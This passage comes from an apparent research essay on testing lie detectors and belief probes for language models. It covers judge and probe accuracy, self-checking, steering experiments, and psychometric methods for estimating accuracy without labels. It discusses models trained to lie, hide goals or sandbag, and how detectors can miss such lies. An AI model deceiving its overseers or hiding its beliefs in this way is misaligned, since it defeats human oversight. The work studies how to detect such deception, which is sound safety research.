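| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, but its AUROC was 0.75, so it often scored lies higher than honest statements. Part of the problem was the cut-off, which Cooney and colleagues had set so that the probe would flag only 1% of answers to ordinary requests. A better cut-off would help, but a researcher would need labelled lies of the same kind to find it.

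Training is only one cause of the decline. Cooney and colleagues also gave the gender system prompt to an ordinary Qwen model without training it. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions again did no better than chance, so they seem unsuited to this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training lowered its score on the trained gender models.

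None of this shows how the detectors would treat honest mistakes. In the trained tests, the honest examples came from control questions that the models were expected to answer truthfully, such as whether a gender model knows the user's age.

### Why the judge had an advantage

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an advantage. The researchers kept a lie only if the model's reasoning revealed what the model believed, and then gave that reasoning to the judge.

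For example, suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals 60 of them. The filter drops the other 40. A judge that catches every lie revealed in the reasoning would then have a detection rate of 100%, compared with 60% on the original 100. The filter could also have changed the probes' scores, but the probes don't read the text the filter uses to select lies. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's result is partly an artefact of their method.

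The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, did badly when it had no reasoning to read. On trivia questions answered by Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning first, its balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.60. It presumably knew the answers to most of these questions, so it could have identified the false statements. But under its instructions an honest error was not a lie, and it couldn't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the model had lied or made a mistake.

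Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among many, even if it only detects something that tends to accompany lying. The strong hope is that detectors could support claims such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with probability at least 95%". They think the weak hope is still plausible but the strong one is far out of reach for now.

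### Asking the model to check its own statements

A much simpler method is to ask the model itself. Wang and colleagues tested this in five settings, including the harmful-wording questions, the password-locked maths model and a model that followed encrypted instructions but denied it. They showed each model a transcript of its own answer, without saying who had written it, and asked it to score from 1 to 100 how likely the answer was to contain a factual error. The average AUROC was 0.82. Fine-tuning the models on examples of honest behaviour and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised the average to 0.88.

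This method can in principle tell a lie from a mistake. A model that sincerely believes Sydney is the capital of Australia should say that claim is accurate, so the method wouldn't flag it, although a truth reader would.

The results are harder to interpret for slips, where a model makes a false statement that it would recognise as false on a second look. Wang and colleagues count slips as lies because they want to catch every false statement detectable from the model's own knowledge. Cooney and colleagues don't, because they require the model to know that the statement is false in the context where it makes it. When Wang and colleagues ran their detectors on answers to ordinary requests, most of the detectors flagged about 5% of the answers, and some of the flagged answers contained errors. Wang and colleagues' definition makes those flags correct, but they may have been false alarms under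 Cooney and colleagues' definition.

Self-checking also fails if the model repeats its false answer when asked to check it. The models that Wang and colleagues trained to lie about something mostly didn't do this. But the researchers hadn't tried to train models to keep up a lie in every setting, so their results are only weak evidence of how such a model would behave.

Probes did worse in their study. With settings closest to the original, their Apollo-style probes on Claude Haiku 3.5 had an AUROC of 0.70 on role-played lies, compared with 0.96 in the original study of Llama 3.3 70B. Trying other layers and settings, and reading only the last token, raised it to 0.82. The probes also did poorly on a model trained to hide its goals, and the researchers dropped the method. They caution that probes might do better with more work.

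### Testing a detector without labelling lies

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests a way to test a detector without labelling any lies. Two equally good players play a game in which lying sometimes helps, and one of them gets the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is useful. However, the detector could learn something specific to the game. In Werewolf, for example, some players are secretly werewolves and have to hide it, so a detector might only learn to recognise werewolves.

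In a game where players lie about their roles, a probe that detects whether a statement is true would probably do as well as one that detects whether the speaker believes it. Players know their own roles, so every lie they tell about them is also false. The game's designer could distinguish the two probes by sometimes giving a player wrong information. When that player sincerely repeated it, the truth probe would flag the statement as a lie and the belief probe wouldn't.

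## Does the probe's reading predict and change what the model does?

A player who sincerely believes wrong information will also act on it, perhaps by voting against an innocent person. Similarly, a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia should make mistakes about embassies and the parliament, even when nobody asks about the capital. These mistakes are evidence of the belief because beliefs help determine what the model does, and researchers can see the mistakes without a truth label.

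A language model's behaviour may also be a better guide to what drives its choices than its own account. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between options described by graded attributes. A model fitted to these choices predicted further ones, but the language models could report only to a limited extent what had driven their choices.

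A researcher can check whether a probe's reading predicts the model's answers that depend on a belief, and whether changing the activation along the probe's direction changes those answers.

### Predicting answers to other questions

Suppose a researcher collects 100 discriminating statements, on which the truth and the model's expected belief differ. Half are false statements that the model seems to accept, like the one about Sydney. The other half are true ones that it seems to reject, such as "Ankara is the capital of Turkey" for a model that thinks the capital is Istanbul. Without this mix, a probe that called everything true would look like a belief reader. The test then has four steps:

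1. For each statement, write a question whose answer depends on it but which doesn't ask about it. "Which city houses Australia's parliament?" would do, but a model might say "Sydney" only because that word often appears near "Australia". "How long is the drive from Australia's parliament to the Sydney Opera House?" is better. A model that takes Sydney to be the capital should say a few minutes, and one that knows about Canberra should say about three hours.
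2. Decide in advance which answers fit the statement and which contradict it.
3. Ask each question in several wordings, and set aside the statements for which the answers don't agree with one another.
4. Run each statement through the model separately, record the probe's reading, and count how often the reading predicts the answers. Do the same with the truth label, which predicts that the model will always answer as if it knew the truth.

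In a hypothetical example, a researcher expects a model to be mistaken about 100 statements, but its answers match the expected mistake on only 70 and are correct on the other 30.

| Predictor | Right where the model acts on the mistake (of 70) | Right where it acts on the truth (of 30) | Total (of 100) | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth label | 0 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Probe A | 62 | 24 | 86 | 84% |
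| Probe B | 6 | 28 | 34 | 51% |
| Probe C | 67 | 3 | 70 | 53% |

Probe A's results suggest that it tracks belief. When its reading contradicts the truth, the model is usually acting on a mistake, and when its reading matches the truth, the model usually isn't. Probe B's results suggest that it tracks truth, since it predicts the model's behaviour hardly better than the truth label does. The two differ on only eight statements, and the probe predicts correctly on six of them. Eight coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven 29% of the time.

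Probe C also beats the label easily, but it classifies almost every common misconception as true, whether or not this model shares it, as a probe would if it tracked what people often say. Its total is high only because the model shares most of the misconceptions. The average of the two rates, a form of balanced accuracy, reveals the problem. The 30 statements on which the researcher guessed wrong about the model are therefore useful and worth keeping.

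A sound probe could also fail this test if the model is inconsistent. A model might have learned "the parliament is in Canberra" and "the capital is Sydney" from different texts and never connected them. The researcher therefore asks several questions about each statement. If the answers disagree for most statements, the model may have no stable belief for the probe to read. Wilder argues in *do llms have beliefs* that attributing beliefs to models is productive if their behaviour is coherent enough to support predictions.

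Geng (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, found that long sessions of reading or talking shift the beliefs models state, and that their behaviour changes accordingly. If the probe reads the statement in a fresh conversation and the model answers the question at the end of a long one, a mismatch between the reading and the answer might only mean that the long conversation changed the model's belief.

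Yang and Jia come closest to a real prediction test. Their truth-labelled probes predicted whether a model would take back an answer better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The model wasn't asked to check itself, so the retraction is behaviour that depends on what it thinks of the answer. The model's uncertainty was a much weaker predictor of retraction, which counts against the idea that the probe was only detecting hesitation. But a retraction is still a judgement about the same answer the probe reads. If the belief caused an error on a different question, such as one about driving times, that would be better evidence, because it would show that the belief affects more than the model's judgement of that answer.

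Researchers could instead train a probe on the model's behaviour. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes learned to predict which answer DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before replying, would finally give to multiple-choice questions. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, was right 88% of the time, and a linear probe only 32%. An attention probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, so the first attention probe was finding information that the activations already contained. Because a probe like this learns what the model is going to say, it can't separate belief from assertion. However, the gap between the two probes suggests that when a linear probe fails to predict behaviour in the test above, the activations may still hold the information in a form that it can't read.

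### Pushing an activation along the probe's direction

A probe's reading could predict behaviour without having anything to do with what causes it. To test for causation, researchers use steering, adding a vector to the model's activations while it processes text. They usually add it to the residual stream, the running vector for each token. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, each layer reads from this stream and adds its output to it, so a change at one layer reaches all the later ones.

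Take a model that knows the capital is Canberra. The aim is to see whether a push makes it act as if the capital were Sydney:

1. Fit the probe on other statements, and call its direction $v$.
2. Write a prompt that contains the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia", perhaps as a line in a letter, followed by the question about the drive to the Opera House. Record how probable the model finds "a few minutes" and "about three hours".
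3. Run the prompt again. At the last token of the statement, replace the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.
4. Check whether probability has moved from "about three hours" to "a few minutes".
5. Repeat this with other strengths, with the push reversed, and with random vectors of the same length.

The prompt includes the letter because the question about the drive doesn't contain the statement, and the researcher needs the statement's activation in order to push it. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the use criterion with a model that has to recommend the cheaper of two record players, which cost $50 and $75. A researcher pushes its activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false", and the model then recommends the $75 one "because it is cheaper". The example shows well what a belief should do, but a real prompt about record players wouldn't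 include that sentence, so the researcher would have to work out where the model makes the comparison. Putting the statement into the prompt solves this problem, but the push might then only change how far the model trusts the letter.

It also matters how hard to push. *COMPASS* (2026) gives a method for individual attention heads, the units within a layer's attention mechanism that work in parallel. The push is

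$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,v$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along $v$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 4, the activation moves by two units, or four standard deviations. A given $\alpha$ then means the same thing for every head.

Steering too strongly will turn the output into nonsense. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of models' numerical reports about themselves, used three steering strengths at which the text stayed well formed and had another model compare the steered responses. If a direction has the effect its name suggests, the judging model should detect that effect more often than chance, and more often as the steering gets stronger.

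The change also has to fit the content of the statement. Yetman points out that someone could use a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk without making use of anything the map represents. Any big enough push will change a model's answers somehow, but only a change from "three hours" to "a few minutes" fits the statement about Sydney.

### Patching and steering in 2023

Marks and Tegmark ran an early version of this test in *The Geometry of Truth*, on Meta's LLaMA-2 models. To find which activations to change, they first used patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. One prompt ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada, and another with the claim that Toronto is. The model had to label each claim TRUE or FALSE. Marks and Tegmark saved all the activations from the Toronto prompt. Then they ran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing the activation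 for one token at one layer with the saved one, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards TRUE.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of activations mattered. One was over the city's name, and another, late in the model, already contained the verdict. The third was over the statement's last word and full stop. Marks and Tegmark thought this group probably contained a representation of truth, because it summed up the whole statement.

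They then steered that third group. The test statements were Spanish–English translations, such as the claim that "fruta" means "goat", and most of the probes came from other subjects. For each statement they measured the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, and averaged it. Call this average $PD^+$ for true statements, $PD^-$ for false ones, and $PD^-_*$ for false ones after the push. The effect is

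$$\frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

which is 0 if the push does nothing, and 1 if the model now calls false statements true as confidently as it does real ones. With made-up averages of 0.8 for true statements, −0.6 for false ones and 0.5 for false ones after the push, it would be 1.1/1.4, or 0.79. They measured the opposite push, from true to false, in the same way. These are some of their results:

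| Probe trained on | Type of probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
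| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A probe trained on cities could make a model call a wrong Spanish translation true, so the model was using something that the two subjects share. But Marks and Tegmark measured only the model's verdict. They didn't check whether a model that now accepted "goat" would also use the word wrongly in a translation.

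In the last row of the table, the probe for likely text classified statements badly on some subjects, yet pushing along its direction had a large effect. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because true translations are also much more probable than false ones, but they list it among the questions they couldn't answer. Either way, pushing along a direction can have a large effect even when we wouldn't call the direction a belief.

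The difference between the two types of probe is also interesting, because they classified the translations about equally well. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Let $d$ be the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push so that, by the probe's own score, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. For the difference-of-averages probe, the push is simply $d$. For logistic regression with weights $w$, it is

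$$\frac{w \cdot d}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

which is the part of $d$ that lies along $w$, and is never longer than $d$.

In the toy model, the activation contains a tag $b$, which the later layers use, and a trace $c$ of the right answer, which they ignore. Nearly all true statements have $b = c = 1$ and nearly all false ones have $b = c = -1$, so $d$ is about $(2, 2)$. The logistic-regression probe scored statements by $b + 2c$, so its push is $(1.2, 2.4)$. This push moves a false statement's $b$ from −1 to 0.2, whereas adding $d$ moves it to 1.

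So $d$ steers this model perfectly, and it would do so whatever else it contained, because it includes everything that differs on average between true and false statements. But as a probe, $d$ gives a score of 0, neither true nor false, to the model's mistake about Sydney, where $b$ is 1 and $c$ is −1, even though the model firmly believes it. Steering can show that some part of a direction affects the model's behaviour, but only the prediction test can check whether the probe's readings follow the model's mistakes.

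### Steering since 2025

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria to linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models separated true from false statements well, which satisfies the accuracy criterion. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, which they count as meeting the use criterion. Coherence was only moderate, and probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Single heads gave the most encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which holds that a state is a belief because of the role it plays.

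This is the most direct attempt so far to apply the criteria together, and its results on use show more than a probe's score could. However, the toy probe $b + 2c$ meets the same four criteria and misreads every mistake the model makes. The results are therefore stronger evidence that models have states that work like beliefs than that a probe can be trusted when a model is wrong.

Yang and Jia's steering experiments come closer to testing behaviour that depends on a belief. Using general-knowledge questions unrelated to retraction, they subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones. They then added or subtracted the resulting vector only at the last token of a model's answer. In all three models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, steering towards "wrong" made the model retract its answer more than 70% of the time, and steering towards "right" brought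 retractions close to zero.

The push towards "wrong" also made models less likely to stop after the answer and more likely to add details, such as a politician's birthplace, that could expose the mistake. When Yang and Jia pushed Llama 3.1 8B at the point where it had gone wrong in a school maths problem, it reached the right answer in 20% of cases. This is roughly what we'd expect of someone who suddenly thinks they have made a mistake. But the 70% covers the whole dataset, including right answers, so the model was presumably taking back some of those too. A push that just made it more cautious about whatever it had said would have the same effect.

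### What a successful push leaves open

A direction that changes a model's answers could govern several things besides belief. It might control the verdict "true", the model's willingness to assert something, or its agreement with the text in front of it. Suppose a letter claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia and that Perth is on the east coast. The model knows that both claims are false. A researcher pushes the activation at the end of the claim about Sydney towards "true". In the simplest case, the model's answers would be:

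| What the direction governs | Is the letter right about the capital? | How long is the drive from parliament to the Opera House? | Which coast is Perth on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about the capital | Yes | A few minutes | West |
| The verdict "true" | Yes | About three hours | West |
| Willingness to assert | A firmer no | About three hours, stated firmly | West, stated firmly |
| Agreement with the letter | Yes | A few minutes | East |

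An experiment with only the question about the letter can't distinguish belief from the verdict or from agreement with the letter. The question about the drive rules out the verdict as an explanation, and the question about Perth rules out general agreement with the letter.

A probe trained on whether the model succeeded at a task may detect the model's verdict rather than its reasoning. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a test in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The models were right about nearly all the sentences that followed and wrong about nearly all the contradictions. A probe trained to tell success from failure on this test may therefore have learned only which answer the model was committed to giving.

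Agreement with the text is harder to rule out, because steering and context may work in similar ways. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* proposes that both change how strongly a model believes in a "latent concept", and that steering does this by changing the prior, the probability the model starts with. One such concept might be that the letter comes from a novel set in an alternative Australia. Steering that raised this concept's probability would make the model give a shorter drive to the Opera House without changing what it thinks about the real country.

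Models also seem to store different people's beliefs in the same place. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied prompts in which Anna believes that a red cup is blue. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what is true. Steele and colleagues propose that a shared slot holds the value and a separate mechanism selects whose value the question is about. When they swapped the slot's contents between the two kinds of question, the answers of three models (Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B) moved 87% to 95% of the way to the swapped value. If a truth direction runs through a slot like this, pushing along it could change what the model says about Anna's belief as easily as what it says about the cup. Researchers who steer a belief should therefore also ask the model what the characters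 in the prompt believe.

Herrmann and Levinstein raise the more general difficulty that nobody knows the overall procedure a model uses to turn beliefs into text. In their grammar example, if a researcher edits a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is" than "are", and everyone can agree on that prediction beforehand. But the effect of a changed belief depends on what the model is trying to do, and a model trying to mislead its user might give a longer drive time when it thought the drive was shorter.

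A partial remedy is to study how the model uses its beliefs before intervening on them. If it reliably gives correct driving times for dozens of countries whose capitals it knows, we have some idea of how it uses such beliefs and can predict what it should answer after the intervention. This wouldn't work for a model that answered honestly about geography but dishonestly about itself, because how it uses beliefs about capitals would be little guide to how it would use a belief about its own goals.

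If pushing the activations along a probe's direction changes nothing, that is also only weak evidence that the model doesn't use what the probe reads. The researcher may have pushed in the wrong place. In the patching experiment in *The Geometry of Truth*, only three groups of activations mattered. The direction may also be a poor match for the one the model uses. Among the probes trained on cities, logistic regression barely moved the smaller model's verdicts, while the difference of averages moved them a long way. Before concluding that the model doesn't use what the probe reads, a researcher should at least try other layers and another way of fitting the direction.

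## Can measures of belief be checked against one another without knowing the belief?

A researcher who wants to know whether a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia can read a probe, ask the model directly, or see how it handles a question that depends on where the capital is. Any of these measures could be wrong, and she can't look up the belief to find out which. Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as anxiety, and doctors have it with diseases that no test detects perfectly. Both have developed ways of checking imperfect measures against one another.

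### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, considered how to validate a test when no available standard is fully valid. In their hypothetical example, students' test scores correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. To decide, Cronbach and Meehl compare the scores with other measures. The scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, 0.55 with how badly the students think after painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition.

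Cronbach and Meehl call the set of laws that connect an unobservable quality to other things a nomological network. Some of the laws must involve things we can observe, or the claim that a test measures the quality has no content. If the predicted relations hold, we have reason to think the test does measure it, but Cronbach and Meehl say we never prove this. If two tests that should agree don't, we can't tell from that alone whether one of the tests is wrong or our idea of the quality is.

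For belief, the network would include the expectations that a model asserts what it believes when it has no reason not to, that it acts on those beliefs, and that some of them are false. The last expectation matters because a measure can match a standard too well. Psychologists choose items for children's intelligence tests partly because older children do better on them, but Cronbach and Meehl would suspect an item that correlated 0.95 with age, since children of the same age differ in intelligence. Similarly, we should suspect a belief probe that matches the truth labels almost perfectly on a subject where the model makes many mistakes.

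Truth labels can still be a good place to start. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer partly because it roughly agreed with touch. It proved better than touch because different observers got the same reading, and samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading every time. People now trust the thermometer over touch when they disagree. Similarly, a probe first found with truth labels could replace them as a guide to belief if its readings fitted the model's behaviour better than the labels did.

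Psychologists themselves haven't always followed this advice. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers test their measures against a nomological network, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Two checks on the probe alone

Researchers can check a probe for coherence without any labels, and in 2022 Burns and colleagues used coherence to train one. According to Levinstein and Herrmann, the method takes pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat" and trains the probe to give them scores $p^+$ and $p^-$ that keep the penalty $(1-p^+-p^-)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$ small. Scores of 0.99 and 0.01 have a penalty of 0.0001, whichever sentence is true, while 0.6 and 0.4 have a penalty of 0.16. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on LLaMA 30b, the penalties were low but accuracy was only 50% to 57%, usually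 because the probe had learned which sentence contained "not". A better probe could still track common opinion, which can be as consistent as the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that coherence alone is too weak to identify belief, and they note that Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023.

Uniformity has the same weakness. Most people have opinions about cities, numbers and animals, so a probe that tracked common opinion could work equally well on all three topics. The consistent truth directions that Mendozza and Søgaard found could come from common opinion too.

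### Same trait, different methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed that a test should agree with different measures of the same trait (convergent validity) but not too closely with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). For instance, psychologists lost confidence in an early test of "social intelligence" because its parts correlated as highly with a test of mental alertness as with one another.

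Two measures can correlate highly because they share a method as well as because they measure the same trait. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed data that Kelley and Krey had published in 1934 on schoolchildren's characters, measured both by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with the word-association score for courtesy. The higher correlation mostly arose because the same classmates had rated both traits. To separate the effect of the method from that of the trait, a researcher needs to measure at least two traits by at least two methods.

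For a probe, a good second trait would be what the model takes most people to think. The researcher could measure this with another probe, trained on whether most people accept a statement, and by asking the model, "Do most people think this is true?" Here are invented correlations for two belief probes, on statements where common opinion and the model's expected belief often differ:

| Compared with the belief probe | What the two measures share | Good probe | Bad probe |
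|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model "Is this true?" | Trait | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| The probe for common opinion | Method | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Asking "Do most people think this is true?" | Neither | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The bad probe correlates more strongly with the model's account of what other people think than with the model's direct answer. It therefore fails even Campbell and Fiske's weaker requirement, that a measure should agree more with another measure of the same trait than with a measure that shares neither trait nor method. Without this comparison, its correlation of 0.45 with the direct answer would look respectable.

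Methods of measuring belief differ from one another by degree. Campbell and Fiske call agreement between very similar methods reliability, and agreement between very different ones validity. Two linear probes trained on the same statements at neighbouring layers would probably agree closely, but only reliability would be shown by this. A direct answer and a behavioural test differ more, but both rely on text the model produces, so a model could deliberately hide a belief in both. A probe trained on the model's answers could hardly count as a different method from asking the model directly.

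### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Correlations can show that measures fit together, but sometimes we can also estimate how often each one is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did this for medical records, where observers may record the same fact about a patient differently and nobody knows the true answer. According to the documentation for the statistics program Stan, their model has three kinds of unknown: the true category of each item, how common each category is, and how each observer tends to respond to items of each category. The EM algorithm starts with a guess at the true categories, such as the majority's view, and uses it to estimate each observer's error rates. It then uses the error rates to improve the guess, giving more weight to the better observers, and repeats both steps until the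 estimates stop changing much.

With three measures and two categories, there is a formula that doesn't need repeated guessing. It comes from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, who wanted to combine unreliable sources of labels for training data. Suppose each measure gives $+1$ if it indicates that the model believes a statement and $-1$ if it indicates that the model disbelieves it. Let $B$ be the actual belief, coded the same way. For measure 1, define

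$$a_1 = \text{average of } m_1 B$$

The product $m_1B$ is $+1$ when the measure is right and $-1$ when it is wrong, so $a_1$ is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for one that performs at chance. The measure's accuracy is $(1+a_1)/2$.

We can't compute $a_1$ directly because we don't know $B$. But $B^2$ is always 1, so

$$m_1 m_2 = (m_1 B)(m_2 B)$$

We can compute the average of the left-hand side, $C_{12}$, which is the share of statements on which the two measures agree minus the share on which they disagree. Now assume that the test set has equal numbers of believed and disbelieved statements, that each measure errs equally often on both kinds, and that once we know the belief, one measure's errors tell us nothing about another's. Then the average of the product is the product of the averages:

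$$C_{12} = a_1a_2, \qquad C_{13} = a_1a_3, \qquad C_{23} = a_2a_3$$

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves $a_1^2$, so

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{C_{23}}}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a probe and the model's direct answers agree on 74% of statements, the probe and a behavioural test agree on 70%, and the answers and the behavioural test agree on 65%. The average products are then 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. For the probe, $a_1$ is the square root of $0.48 \times 0.40 / 0.30$, which is 0.8. Dividing 0.48 and 0.40 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for the answers and 0.5 for the behavioural test. The estimated accuracies are therefore 90% for the probe, 80% for the answers and 75% for the behavioural test, calculated without knowing any of the model's beliefs.

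The average product of two measures is misleading if either measure is biased towards one verdict. For example, two measures that classified every statement as believed would have an average product of 1 and look perfect. Subtracting the product of the two measures' averages corrects for this and gives their covariance, which is 0 in this example. If half the statements in the test set are believed and half are disbelieved, the rest of the calculation is unchanged.

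The estimates also need many statements. With 100 statements, the figure of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.1. Even if the other two figures were exact, an error of that size in either direction would change the probe's estimated accuracy to 85% (at 0.40) or 99% (at 0.20). With 1,000 statements, the range is 88% to 92%.

The formula gives the size of each $a$ but not its sign, because the average products would be the same if all three measures were wrong as often as they are now right. *Embroid* (2023) uses this method to improve few-shot classification, in which a model sorts texts after seeing only a few examples. It settles the sign by assuming that every source is right more often than not.

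The formula also assumes that the language model has a belief about every statement, which won't be true for subjects missing from its training data. Dawid and Skene's statistical model allows more than two categories, so researchers could add "no belief" as a third and estimate how often each measure wrongly reports a belief. This would suit a behavioural test, which can return "no belief" when the language model's answers to several questions conflict.

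### Two measures and two groups

Researchers can estimate the accuracy of measures even with only two of them, if what they are looking for is more common in one group than in another. Hui and Walter (1980) show how in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, using two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. One group came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from a sanatorium in Missouri.

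| | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both tests negative | 528 | 367 |

The method needs two groups because each mostly reveals a different error. Hardly anyone in the school district had the disease, so among the 537 people with a negative Mantoux test, the 9 with a positive Tine test were probably false alarms, a rate of 1.7%. In the sanatorium, most people with a positive Mantoux test were ill, so among those 918 people, the 31 with a negative Tine test were probably missed cases, a rate of 3.4%. Hui and Walter's full method allows for errors in the Mantoux test too. It uses the table's six independent proportions to estimate six unknowns, which are two error rates for each test and the share of ill people in each group. It estimates that 2.7% of the school group and 71.7%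 of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that the Tine test gave false alarms for 1.6% of healthy people and missed 3.1% of cases.

Hui and Walter could partly check their estimates against 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed. The Tine test had missed 3.3% of these cases and the Mantoux test 3.0%, compared with estimates of 3.1% and 3.4%. This is encouraging, particularly because the two tests are similar. Hui and Walter say it is reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the Tine and Mantoux tests both rely on a reaction in the skin of the arm.

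A researcher studying a model could use one set of statements that it mostly accepts and another that it mostly rejects. However, the method would fail because it assumes that each measure has the same error rates in both groups. Suppose the groups are ordinary facts and obvious falsehoods. A probe that detects truth rather than belief would make few errors in either, so its estimated error rates would be low. But on popular misconceptions that the model shares, it would be wrong about the model's belief nearly every time. In the tuberculosis example, a confirmed case in a school was presumably much like one in a sanatorium, but a model's true and mistaken beliefs may differ in the very property the probe detects.

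### When the measures share a cue

The calculation with three measures relies most on the assumption of independent errors. If two measures make the same mistakes, they will agree more often and so look more accurate than they are. Suppose that in the earlier illustration the probe and the direct answers both respond to how familiar a statement sounds, and that this raises their average product from 0.48 to 0.60. The estimates become 95% for the probe, 84% for the answers and 72% for the behavioural test, so the two measures that share a fault look more accurate than before and the behavioural test looks less accurate. If the average product rose above 0.75, the probe's estimated accuracy would exceed 100%, which would show that an assumption was wrong. Fu and colleagues choose their groups of three so that no two sources depend on each other once the right answer is known. A researcher with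 five or six measures could do the same, for example by never putting two probes in one group.

If all three measures share the cue, the results will not reveal it. The calculation gives each measure's accuracy in tracking whichever hidden variable accounts for their agreement, and that variable may not be belief. Suppose that all three measures track common opinion, with the same accuracies of 90%, 80% and 75%, and that the model shares common opinion on 70% of the statements. The average products are still 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, so the calculation gives the same accuracies. But the probe now matches the model's belief on only 66% of statements, the answers on 62% and the behavioural test on 60%. Uebersax (1989), in *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement*, warns that for some kinds of rating, methods like this give only an upper bound on accuracy, as the 90% would be here.

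The methods' record in other fields is therefore only partly reassuring. Fu and colleagues found that their system matched or beat earlier approaches on standard datasets, but the hidden variable there was the correct label, which people could supply. Hui and Walter had the laboratory cultures to check against. None of these works applies the method to a language model's beliefs, for which no comparable check exists.

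### Adding the truth label as a fourth measure

Walter and Irwig, writing about diagnostic tests, describe the temptation to treat one method as free of error, for example by assuming that a senior clinician is always right. If that method does make errors, the estimated error rates of the other methods will be wrong. Researchers who score a belief probe against truth labels similarly treat the labels as a perfect measure of what the model believes. They could instead treat the labels as one more imperfect measure and estimate their accuracy.

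Suppose the model is wrong about 30 of 100 statements, half of them true and half false. The truth label is then a 70% accurate measure of belief, so its $a$ is 0.4. The table shows the average products in three invented cases. The probe is 90% accurate about whatever it tracks, the answers are 80% accurate and the behavioural test is 75% accurate.

| | All three track belief | All three track truth | Only the probe tracks truth |
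|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and answers | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Probe and behaviour | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Answers and behaviour | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Truth label and probe | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Truth label and answers | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Truth label and behaviour | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Estimated accuracy of the truth label | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Estimated accuracy of the probe | 90% | 90% | 66% |

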